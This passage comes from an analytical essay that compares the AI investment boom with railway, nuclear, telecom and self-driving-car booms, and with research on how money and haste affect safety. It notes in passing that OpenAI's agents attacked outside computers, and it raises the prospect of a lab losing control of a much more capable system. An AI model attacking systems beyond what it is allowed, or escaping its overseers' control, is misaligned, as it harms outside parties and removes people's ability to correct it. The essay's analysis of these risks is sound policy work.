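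These findings can be reconciled, because a share can be fairly priced against this year's dividend while the company builds the lines that will reduce next year's. The insiders' losses also suggest that they believed in the boom. By the same logic, AI founders who keep most of their shares are probably sincere, but they could still be wrong. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, found little evidence in the crash for Pástor and Veronesi's idea that prices fall because the whole economy is about to adopt the technology.

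Railways began to merge during the boom, before any were in financial trouble. Three companies formed the Midland Railway in 1844, and three others formed the London and North Western in 1846. The East Anglian joined the Great Eastern in 1862. Parliament grouped most of the remaining companies into four in 1923. Trains kept running throughout, including on lines that had impoverished their investors.

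### Fifty years to compulsory brakes

Parliament created the railway inspectorate in 1840, before the mania. Its inspectors, mostly army engineers, examined new passenger lines, and from 1842 the government could postpone an opening on their advice. They also investigated accidents and recommended improvements, but they had little power over a line once it was open.

Inspection before opening had limits similar to those of testing AI models. In 1846 the chief inspector, General Charles Pasley, approved an iron bridge over the River Dee at Chester. In May 1847 one of its girders broke under a train and five people died. Engineers did not yet understand how cast iron behaved in a bridge of that design, so inspectors had no reliable test for the weakness.

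Other dangers had known remedies, which spread slowly. At first most companies kept trains apart by time. A signalman waited a set number of minutes after one train before sending the next, which worked unless the train in front broke down. Three inventions made this much safer:

- With block working, signalmen use the telegraph to confirm that a stretch of track is empty before they let a train into it.
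- Interlocking connects signals and points mechanically, so that a signalman can't give two trains conflicting routes.
- Continuous automatic brakes act on every carriage and come on by themselves if a train splits.

Block working and interlocking were available by the 1860s, and automatic brakes by the 1870s. In accident reports, inspectors repeatedly urged companies to adopt them. Companies objected to the cost, and some argued that drivers would become careless if they relied on signals. Governments hesitated to require the equipment because they feared that companies would then no longer feel responsible for safety. In the 1870s Parliament settled for making companies report how much of the equipment they had installed. Many large English companies had installed most of it by the late 1880s, but others still had not.

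On June 12, 1889, a crowded Sunday-school excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the engine could pull the front ones over the hill. This disabled the train's brakes on the rear carriages, leaving only a hand brake and stones under the wheels to hold them. They ran back down the hill into the next train, which had set off after the usual interval. About 80 people died, many of them children. Automatic brakes would have held the carriages, and block working would have kept the second train back until the line ahead was clear.

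Within three months Parliament gave the government power to require all three safeguards on passenger lines. Parliament had created the inspectorate 49 years earlier, and the inspectors had been recommending much of the equipment for decades.

Financial pressure explains only part of the delay. The mania left many railways with poor returns, which probably made them reluctant to buy brakes, but the Armagh accident happened forty years after share prices reached their lowest point. The clearer pattern is that disclosure led many companies to fit the brakes, and the rest had to be compelled. Most AI safety laws still require only disclosure.

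Chakravorti writes that the modern prospectus evolved as a correction to the railway manias. It helped investors judge their risks but did nothing to protect passengers.

### Nuclear power: the orders stop, then the accident

American utilities expected electricity demand to keep growing by about 7% a year, as it had for decades. General Electric and Westinghouse started a rush of nuclear orders in the mid-1960s by selling about a dozen plants at fixed prices. They lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these sales, but the prices helped convince other utilities that nuclear power was cheap. Utilities ordered around 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, and about 40 more in 1973.

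Demand growth then slowed sharply. A utility that plans for 7% annual growth expects to need 97% more electricity after ten years, but at 2.5% it needs only 28% more. A reactor could take ten years to build, so utilities often discovered the mistake after spending much of the money. Reactors that utilities started between 1966 and 1977 also cost about three times the original estimates on average.

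Utilities cancelled nearly half of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered, including every one ordered between 1975 and 1978. A public agency in Washington State finished only one of its five reactors and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Elsewhere, regulators let utilities recover the cost of abandoned reactors through many households' electricity bills. Frontier AI labs can't make captive customers cover their losses, so the people who finance them have more reason to scrutinize their plans.

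The nuclear industry began without settling how safe its reactors were. In the late 1950s, reactor sellers refused to build reactors unless the federal government shielded them from full liability for accidents, according to Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation in 1975. Rothwell (1992) writes in *Can Nuclear Power Compete?* that a rapidly changing industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed the NRC's staff.

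Slow regulation may still have made reactors safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of reactor licensing in the 1970s, found that longer reviews were associated with fewer reportable safety events. The reviews may not have caused the difference, since reviewers might have spent longer on plants whose owners were already more careful.

On March 28, 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. About half of the reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake but caught it in time. Nobody effectively warned the crew in Pennsylvania.

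Utilities placed their last reactor order of the period in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, which is often blamed for ending the nuclear boom. The accident led to more cancellations in an industry that was already shrinking.

### An industry that learned to inspect itself

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. The institute sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant is badly run faces embarrassment in front of peers. A good grade can also lower a plant's insurance costs.

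Utilities spent heavily on training too. They had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. Their training staff grew eightfold in a decade, while the number of operating reactors grew by 66%. Unplanned emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s.

Nuclear operators' cooperation on safety is one of the best examples of a race to the top, and it happened after investment had stopped. Operators knew that another meltdown anywhere could close every plant in the country. AI labs have some of the same motive, since one lab's disaster would probably bring strict rules for all of them. But most utilities had local monopolies, so they could tell each other about their mistakes without losing customers. A frontier lab that explains exactly how its safeguards failed may be helping a competitor.

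The regulator mattered as well. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. The owner replaced its top managers only after the shutdown. The evaluators now working inside AI labs resemble the institute's inspectors, but no American agency routinely licenses frontier models and shuts down unsafe ones.

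### What happened when nuclear plants had to compete

Around 2000, many US states stopped setting electricity prices for power producers, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete in wholesale markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would cut corners.

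The study compares the change in incidents at plants that were sold with the change at plants that were not. If incidents fell by three a year at the sold plants and by one at the others, it would attribute a fall of one to the national trend and the remaining two to the sale. Using this method, Hausman found fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. Each estimate is imprecise because such events are rare. The sold plants also generated much more electricity over the same period, so reduced operation does not explain the safety improvements.

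In a summary of the work, Hausman (2014) suggests that profit was the reason. A running reactor is cheap to operate, so a shutdown is expensive. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells each megawatt-hour for $20 more than it costs to produce, its owner loses $480,000 for every day it stands idle. Better maintenance that lowers the yearly chance of a 60-day shutdown by 5 percentage points is then worth $1.4 million a year to an owner in a competitive market. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less to gain.

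This result gives some support to the argument that commercial success pays for safety, but it depends on someone being able to shut the plant down. Hausman warns that the result might disappear with a weaker regulator. Owners don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe, and the data can't directly measure the risk of one. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may also skip repairs, because there are no future profits to protect.

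The study is also about running machines that already exist. The closest equivalent in AI is keeping a released model reliable, where outages and accidents cost a lab sales. But when a lab is rushing to train its next model, delay costs it money and an accident might not. For example, OpenAI resumed training within weeks of its agents attacking outside computers.

### The internet that doubled every 100 days

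Congress opened American telephone markets to competition in 1996, just as millions of people were going online. Companies raised money for new fibre networks partly on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The claim had some basis in 1995 and 1996, when traffic grew about a hundredfold in total, but traffic then went back to doubling roughly once a year, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003). Over the next four years it grew about 16-fold, whereas doubling every 100 days would have meant growth of about 25,000-fold.

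The claim gained authority as people repeated it. Laser Focus World traces it to a press release in February 1997 from WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNet ran one of the largest internet networks. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published the same growth rate. The department's source was another company's paper, which used data only through 1996 and relied partly on WorldCom. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), later wrote that in 1999 data traffic had doubled every 90 days.

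Simple arithmetic was enough to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculates in *Internet growth* that if traffic had grown at that rate from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock, at a time when most people still had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second.

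Many experts knew at the time that the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers on a professional mailing list what they had believed. The veterans at large companies had been sure by the late 1990s, but they had not said so in public. Some did not want to embarrass a colleague in a small profession. Others found the claim useful, because requests for more equipment got little scrutiny while people believed the internet was growing explosively.

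AT&T's internet division had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. At a meeting at the end of 2000, Odlyzko, who then worked in AT&T's research laboratory, persuaded the division's managers that it was only about doubling. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was gaining on its rivals instead of losing to them. Many people at the meeting seemed disappointed. The story that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get money from head office.

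Odlyzko also wrote that if the internet really grew 16-fold a year, the first company into a market might have an unbeatable advantage, so no price would be too high to get there first.

Even companies with accurate traffic forecasts suffered. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, assumed that traffic would only double each year, but also that competitors would struggle to get special fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Competitors got all of these, partly because investors who believed the wilder forecasts were paying. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. A lab that plans cautiously could suffer in the same way if more optimistic rivals build so much that the price of AI collapses.

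*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) puts more emphasis on the changes in technology and regulation that set off the boom. Those changes made forecasts very uncertain, so the bad number was probably not the only cause. Without it, companies might still have built too much fibre, though surely less.

### Dark fibre and bankrupt carriers

By June 2001 about 95% of American fibre was idle, or "dark", according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. In early 2003 the research company TeleGeography estimated that only 10% of fibres carried traffic and that those fibres used only 10% of their channels, or 1% of the network's capacity. If traffic doubled each year, it would take between six and seven years to fill that capacity.

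These figures make the carriers look more foolish than they were. Digging the trench costs far more than the fibre, so it makes sense to lay dozens of extra strands while the ground is open and add the expensive electronics later. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* says that people often confused the share of dark fibre with the share of unused equipment or bandwidth. Unused equipment is the better measure of waste, and there was a lot of it too. One analyst estimated that internet traffic used only 5% to 15% of the backbone capacity that carriers had fully equipped.

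Carriers got into financial trouble despite growing traffic because prices fell even faster. Morgan Stanley estimated that bandwidth prices could fall by 60% in 2001. At that rate, a carrier whose traffic doubled would still lose 20% of its revenue while owing the same debt.

FCC chairman Michael Powell told the Senate in July 2002 that the telecom industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion of market value in two years, and he estimated its debts at nearly $1 trillion (Powell, 2002, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*). WorldCom had just filed for bankruptcy after an accounting scandal. By October more than 60 companies had failed, and Powell (2002) told investors that he would not rule out any merger in advance. SBC bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Verizon bought what was left of WorldCom in 2006.

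The reference site Caslon cites an OECD estimate that American companies sold more than $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for $4 billion, or about 13 cents on the dollar.

Powell reported that 23 carriers had gone bankrupt since November 2001 with only very minor interruptions to service. The FCC helped by monitoring weak companies and asking courts to protect their customers, and carriers could not cut people off without notice. American law has no similar procedure to ensure that someone keeps monitoring a failed AI lab's models for misuse.

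The cuts harmed the telecom industry's future more than its current service. Noam (2006) writes that capital investment dropped by half and research withered. May (2002), in *A Revolution That Has Yet to Occur*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the cuts left dead zones in mobile phone coverage. Safety research at a struggling AI lab would be similarly vulnerable to cuts, because customers would not notice its loss for some time.

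### Is self-improvement a better story than traffic growth?

The internet traffic story and the AI self-improvement story both hold that growth will be very fast and that the leader will be hard to catch. Both build on a real acceleration, but the evidence for faster AI progress is much better than WorldCom's evidence for its traffic claims.

METR checked Anthropic's progress against the company's internal data, whereas no independent body did anything similar at UUNet. AI companies also have customers waiting. Anthropic has run short of compute, while the internet backbone was mostly unused. Forecasters have lately underestimated AI, whereas almost everyone in telecoms was too optimistic.

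The insiders also behave differently. Telecoms veterans repeated their industry's story or kept quiet while privately thinking it was nonsense, whereas Coxon and other AI researchers have resigned or signed petitions because they fear the story about AI is true. Their sincerity makes a shared pretence less likely, though sincere people can be wrong, as the railway insiders were.

In other ways the self-improvement story is weaker. WorldCom's traffic claim was about the present, so anyone could refute it by multiplying, which isn't possible with a claim about what AI will do in 2028. Outsiders also can't repeat METR's analysis, because most of the best evidence is secret. Google DeepMind, which found no significant speed-up in its own progress, was in roughly the same position as the AT&T researchers who compared WorldCom's claim with their own data.

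The weakest part of the investors' argument is the claim that the leading AI lab will be hard to catch. Global Crossing believed something similar about undersea cables, which are harder to copy than a language model. If labs stay within months of each other, self-improvement could be real and still lower the price of AI without making any one lab rich.

At AT&T, people who wanted a bigger budget benefited from the belief that rivals were growing faster. Teams inside AI labs that want more chips for capabilities research may similarly benefit from the belief that a rival is about to build AI that can improve itself. There is no public evidence that anyone at a lab exaggerates rivals' progress for this reason, but the incentive exists, and safety teams compete for the same chips.

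### How long the assets last

Railway track beds are still in use after 180 years, while AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few. Companies disagree about how long the chips will last. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. A company with $100 billion of chips would report about $18 billion a year in depreciation if it assumes they last five and a half years, and $33 billion if it assumes three.

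A short life matters most in a slump. If an asset lasts L years and loses value evenly, the share left after w idle years is

1 − w/L

After a five-year slump, a track bed that lasts 50 years keeps 90% of its value, fibre that lasts 25 years keeps 80%, and chips that last five years keep none. If chips make up 60% of the cost of an AI data centre, and the building and power supply make up the rest and last 25 years, the data centre keeps 32% of its value.

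Fibre was slightly less durable than this suggests. Communications of the ACM reports that companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the decade after the bust, yet much of the existing capacity stayed unused. Some network engineers say that better fibre became available before anyone needed the old strands. Carriers could pull the new fibre through ducts they had left empty, so the ducts were often the lasting asset. In AI, the lasting asset would probably be the grid connection.

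Odlyzko noticed a similar problem with 25-year contracts for capacity on undersea cables. A customer whose traffic doubled every year would need eight times as much capacity within three years and would have little use for the original link. Odlyzko concluded that such a contract was useful for only about three years. Some of Anthropic's compute commitments run to 2045. A long lease on a site can make sense because its owner can replace the chips, but a commitment to pay for today's chips until 2045 would not.

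### AI beside the earlier booms

| | British railways | US nuclear power | US telecoms | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of finance | Individuals who bought shares | Utilities, which could charge their customers | Shares and nearly $1 trillion of debt | Technology companies' profits, sales of shares in labs, and debt |
| Life of the assets | Many decades | 40 years or more | Decades for ducts and fibre, a few years for electronics | A few years for chips, decades for buildings and power lines |
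| Demand after the bust | Kept growing, but income per mile fell | Grew much more slowly than utilities had forecast | Traffic grew 85% in 2002 while prices collapsed | No general bust yet |
| Consolidation | Began in the boom and ended with four main companies | A few companies now run large groups of reactors | Dozens of failures, then large mergers | SpaceX has absorbed xAI, and larger companies have hired away the staff of weaker labs |
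| Safety or reliability | Key safeguards compulsory from 1889 | Improved after 1979 | Service continued, but investment halved | Labs still largely police themselves |

Consolidation in AI has so far looked more like the railways of 1844 than the telecoms industry of 2002. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google did the same with Character.AI. All three start-ups had found it hard to pay for frontier models on their own. When SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, xAI gained a parent that could raise money from the public, so the deal did not remove a competitor.

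Fewer labs usually means less racing in the models of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but history doesn't always fit that pattern. Britain's railways merged for decades, and some still lacked proper brakes. The buyer's attitude to safety matters as much as the number of companies, and a careful lab that ran out of money might end up with a careless owner.

### How the choice of cases affects the lessons

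Britain's earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, involved spending comparable to about $2 trillion in the American economy of 2010. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls it wildly speculative but finds that it was profitable for investors. The people who lost money in the 1840s had learned from that example, and they ignored warnings because earlier ones had been wrong.

The lessons of the 1840s crash did not last either. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes another boom that added about as much track as the first, helped by opaque accounting and looser regulation. This fits poorly with Perez's view that governments tighten the rules after a crash. In these cases, accidents did far more than financial losses to improve safety.

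The idea that a bust leaves something useful behind relies on examples from industries with durable assets. It fits railways and telecoms ducts well, data centres only partly, and abandoned reactors poorly. Nuclear power is also an odd example of investor enthusiasm, because regulated utilities made most of the decisions and expected their customers to pay.

The safety lessons depend even more on which cases are chosen. Railways had many accidents, but each killed a limited number of people, and inspectors could usually find the cause. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor but released little radiation, so the industry could study what went wrong and train its operators. AI accidents like those seen in 2026 allow the same kind of learning. But if a lab lost control of a much more capable system, there might be no chance to investigate or add safeguards afterwards.

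## What happens to safety when firms run short of money

The histories of railways and nuclear power can't show how money alone affects safety, because laws, technology and demand were changing at the same time. Economists have come closer by comparing individual companies in industries where accidents are common enough to count. Their results seem to conflict, because companies short of money have more accidents, but accidents also rise in booms, when companies have the most money.

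Booms and busts each have good and bad effects on safety. In a boom, a company can afford better equipment and more safety staff. But each hour of production is also worth more, so the company is tempted to put off maintenance, shorten training, work people overtime and hire beginners. In a bust, the safety budget shrinks, but the company also has less reason to hurry.

### Less profit, more accidents

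Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profits in the previous year. Airlines with an operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

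Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, because good managers might be better at both making money and avoiding crashes. The link between profit and safety became stronger. It was strongest among small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that they may have found it easier to pay for safety, or that the regulator watched them more closely. Frontier labs are large too, but no regulator inspects them as closely as aviation authorities inspect airlines.

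A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU), complicates this result. BYU reports that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, the chance of an accident was 7% lower. Airlines were therefore most at risk when they were close to the goal, where a small saving can determine whether managers reach it.

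In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched US workplace injury records for 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%.

Indebted companies may differ from others in many ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

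- In 2004 Congress temporarily let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- Credit dried up from August 2007, which hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due.
- Swings in the price of oil changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses.

In all three cases, injuries fell when companies had more cash or rose when they had less. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow changed injuries by an estimated 8.7%, 11.9% and 8.4%. Each test has weaknesses. In the credit test, injury rates in the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently before the crisis, and the oil test relies on only 19 oil companies. But three unrelated flaws would be unlikely to produce such similar estimates.

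Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to show, since they consist of accidents that don't happen. Cohn and Wardlaw mention BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. US investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. These cuts can also hurt shareholders. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each extra injury costs a company about $99,000, including the higher wages people want for dangerous work.

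Lenders can add to the pressure on a company to cut costs before it runs out of money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become less safe after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors gain more control. Earlier research had mostly stressed the benefits of creditor oversight.

### When metal prices rise, more miners get hurt

In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of haste from those of a lack of cash. They studied American metal mines, which are too small to influence the world price of copper or gold. When the price rises, for reasons outside a mine's control, the mine has more money and more reason to hurry.

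In their model, the number of accidents A depends on output q, safety training T and safety equipment E. Training takes time away from production, so it falls as output rises. Equipment takes money, which is easier to find when the metal's price p is high. The effect of a higher price on accidents is then

dA/dp = A_q × dq/dp + A_T × dT/dq × dq/dp + A_E × dE/dp

where A_q, A_T and A_E are the changes in accidents caused by a little more output, training or equipment. Extra output and lost training both raise accidents, while extra equipment lowers them, so theory can't say which way the total will go. But if a mine receives cash while the price of its metal stays the same, only the equipment term remains, and accidents should fall.

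The data cover 16 metals from 1983 to 2015. After a 1% price rise, mines worked 0.33% more hours in the next quarter and had 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker. A 20% rise would therefore mean roughly 3% more injuries per worker. Inspectors on routine visits also found 0.13% more safety violations for each 1% rise in price. Injuries rose most among people with less than three years in mining, but they rose among experienced miners too, so new staff account for only part of the increase.

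To isolate the effect of cash, Charles and colleagues studied companies that own mines for different metals. If the price of silver goes up, a company with a silver mine and a gold mine has more to spend on both, but it has no new reason to hurry production at the gold mine, because gold is worth no more than before. A 1% rise in the prices of the metals from a company's other mines reduced injuries at a mine by 0.021%. The effect is small, but it is in the same direction as Cohn and Wardlaw's.

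### Do recessions prevent accidents or hide them?

Reported workplace accidents usually fall in recessions. Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, tested whether work actually becomes safer, using data from 16 rich countries, mostly from the mid-1970s to 2001. They suspected that workers hide minor injuries when they are afraid of losing their jobs, so they compared non-fatal accidents with fatal ones, which cannot be hidden.

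Boone and van Ours estimate that if unemployment doubles from 5% to 10%, reported non-fatal accidents fall by about 20%. Fatal accidents fall by only 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The pattern was also weaker in countries with generous unemployment benefits, where losing a job harms workers less. They conclude that recessions change what workers report but have little effect on safety itself.

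Workers' fear of losing their jobs if they report an accident seems to be justified. In *Recessions are bad for workplace safety*, Boone, van Ours and colleagues used Austrian records that link workers to their employers, and found that people who had reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later.

Changes in reporting can't fully explain the rise in mine injuries, though, because severe injuries, which are hard to conceal, also rose with metal prices. National recession data combine many industries, and deaths are rare enough that a modest change in real safety could go unnoticed.

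### One company's shortage and an industry's slump

The studies fit together once we treat demand and money as separate things.

| | The company has money | The company is short of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand is strong** | Haste, but it can pay for safety | Haste and a squeezed safety budget |
| **Demand is weak** | Little haste, and it can pay for safety | Little haste, but a squeezed safety budget |

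When metal prices fall, a mine moves from the top left of the table towards the bottom right. It has less money and less reason to hurry, and in the mining data having less reason to hurry matters more. Cohn and Wardlaw's main comparison adjusts for whatever was happening to each industry in a given year, so it mostly measures the difference between left and right, where less money means more injuries.

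Running short of money is most dangerous for safety when it happens to one company while the rest of the industry is booming, because that company has to keep up with its rivals on a smaller budget. An industry-wide slump is less dangerous, provided that all the companies slow down.

### Uber removes the second operator

The self-driving car industry resembles frontier AI more closely than mining does. Companies spent billions of dollars for years before they had much to sell, and many investors expected the first successful company to take an enormous market.

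On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. It recognized that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the human operator to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

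Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator. It told investigators that this let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made note-taking simpler. The NTSB accepted that the tablet helped, but concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a layer of protection.

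If two people each independently miss one hazard in ten, only one hazard in a hundred gets past both. Real colleagues are less independent than that, but a second person would also have discouraged the first from watching television.

During tests, Uber also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings.

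Uber lost about $4.5 billion in 2017, but it still had billions in the bank and could certainly have paid for a second operator in 40 cars. Its self-driving unit was less secure. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become chief executive in August 2017, considered shutting the unit because it was losing money, according to ABC15's *Uber's vision for self-driving cars unclear after pedestrian death in Arizona*. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* adds that the unit was struggling to meet internal goals and that staff were anxious to impress Khosrowshahi on a test ride planned for April 2018. A team inside a rich company can therefore behave as if it were about to run out of money, because its parent may stop funding it.

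Managers had also received warnings. Fortune (2018) reported that some employees had objected to the move to one operator. Days before the crash, the head of Uber's self-driving truck operations wrote in an email that the cars were "routinely in accidents", according to a leak that Fortune (2018) covered that December. A car had been damaged nearly every other day in February.

Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing, and the federal government only invited them to submit a safety report. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and said that weak oversight, a result of Uber's poor safety culture, contributed to it. It did not list lack of money as a cause.

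When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's automatic braking on, used cameras that alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away, and set up a separate safety department. In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber could have afforded nearly all of these changes before the crash.

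### Argo, Cruise and Waymo

Argo AI is a clearer case of a firm running out of money. Ford and Volkswagen had paid for most of its work on self-driving cars, but they stopped in October 2022 after Argo failed to attract new investors. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its spending to driver-assistance features that would earn money sooner. No accident or regulator had forced the decision. The closure posed little risk to the public because it took Argo's cars off the road. It would have been more worrying if Argo had stayed open while short of money and kept its cars on the road with fewer people to monitor them.

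At Cruise, which General Motors controlled, the accident came before the financial trouble. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

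GM made about $10 billion in profit that year, and Cruise was expanding into new cities, so this looks more like rushing during a boom than cutting back for lack of money. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff in December 2023. A year later, after spending more than $10 billion, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money still needed and growing competition. Accidents can also use up a company's money, so Cohn and Wardlaw had to rule out this reverse effect in their data.

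Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, survived. Its parent, Alphabet, could wait many years for the cars to earn money. Waymo cut jobs in early 2023, but in 2024 it raised another $5.6 billion in a round led by Alphabet. A 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. But in December 2025 the company recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses.

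Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and now offers rides in Waymo's cars (Jones, 2025, *Uber CEO*). Uber's CEO, Dara Khosrowshahi, told a conference that self-driving cars must be around ten times safer than human drivers before people will trust them.

Patient funding probably made Waymo's caution possible but did not guarantee it. Cruise also had a rich parent company, and spent its money on growing faster than its safety work allowed. California's regulator mattered too, since it could take Cruise's cars off the road at once, whereas Arizona acted against Uber only after someone had died.

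### Online platforms cut their safety teams

In late 2022 and 2023, several online platforms cut their trust-and-safety teams, which remove abuse and build tools to find it. The best figures are for Twitter, now called X, because Australian law lets the country's eSafety Commissioner demand answers from platforms. In January 2024 the commissioner published X's answers about its staff worldwide.

| | Before Elon Musk's takeover (October 2022) | May 31, 2023 | Change |
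|---|---|---|---|
| All trust-and-safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust-and-safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators working for contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

X cut safety engineers most and contract moderators least. This fits the idea that companies first cut work with a distant payoff, because engineers build systems to catch future abuse while moderators handle current complaints. But X had also cut its total workforce by about 80%, so it did not single out safety engineers, and contractors may simply have been cheaper to keep.

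The service got worse by X's own measurements. X took 20% longer to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% longer for hateful direct messages. In earlier answers, X said that the share of child sexual exploitation material it detected without a user's report had fallen from 90% to 75% in the three months after the takeover, though it later improved.

X was short of money after Musk's takeover, which left the company with about $13 billion of debt. Musk said in November 2022 that it was losing more than $4 million a day. But he also disagreed with the previous owners about what a platform should remove. In Australia alone, X restored about 6,100 accounts that it had earlier banned. Restoring accounts saves no money, so that decision reflects his views, but the staff cuts could reflect either his views or X's lack of money.

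Meta, by comparison, was not short of money. It made $23 billion in profit in 2022, yet it cut about 21,000 jobs over that winter and the following spring, including some in teams that worked on misinformation and users' well-being. Investors had been complaining about its costs, though Mark Zuckerberg held more than half of the votes and could have ignored them. The shares almost tripled in 2023. Shareholders can therefore influence safety spending even at a profitable company whose founder they can't remove, if the founder also wants a higher share price.

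Australia's law required X to disclose its cuts but did not prevent them. The commissioner also fined X A$610,500 in 2023 for failing to answer some questions about child abuse material. If a regulator could demand similar figures from AI labs, outsiders would no longer have to guess how many people work on safety there.

### What carries over to AI labs

A frontier lab in financial trouble would probably first cut safety work that won't earn money soon, such as research on controlling much more capable models. The same work can also lose resources during a boom. OpenAI's superalignment team ran short of chips when ChatGPT became popular, much as mines neglect training when metal prices are high.

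A financially weak lab might also gamble. Suppose a careful release would leave a lab worth $55 billion for certain, while a rushed release would leave it worth either $90 billion or $10 billion, with equal chances. Rushing is worse on average, at $50 billion, but shareholders can't lose more than their shares, so whether they benefit from rushing depends on how much the lab owes.

| | Careful release | Rushed release, on average |
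|---|---|---|
| Value of the lab | $55 billion | $50 billion |
| Left for shareholders if the lab owes $10 billion | $45 billion | $40 billion |
| Left for shareholders if it owes $50 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |

Shareholders prefer a careful release when the company's debts are small, but prefer to rush when debts are large, because lenders then bear most of the loss if the release goes wrong. Long compute contracts could have the same effect as debt. Rose finds the airline results consistent with this idea but can't separate it from a simple lack of cash. Madsen's finding that airlines were safer when far below their usual financial results counts against it. Airlines may be a poor comparison for AI companies, though, because struggling airlines still had to satisfy inspectors and could not win the whole market by skipping maintenance for a month.

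Whether a slump helps safety depends heavily on how much it slows the race. A rough measure is the amount of safety work a lab does for each new generation of models:

safety work per generation = safety staff × months between generations

| | Safety staff | Months between generations | Researcher-months per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
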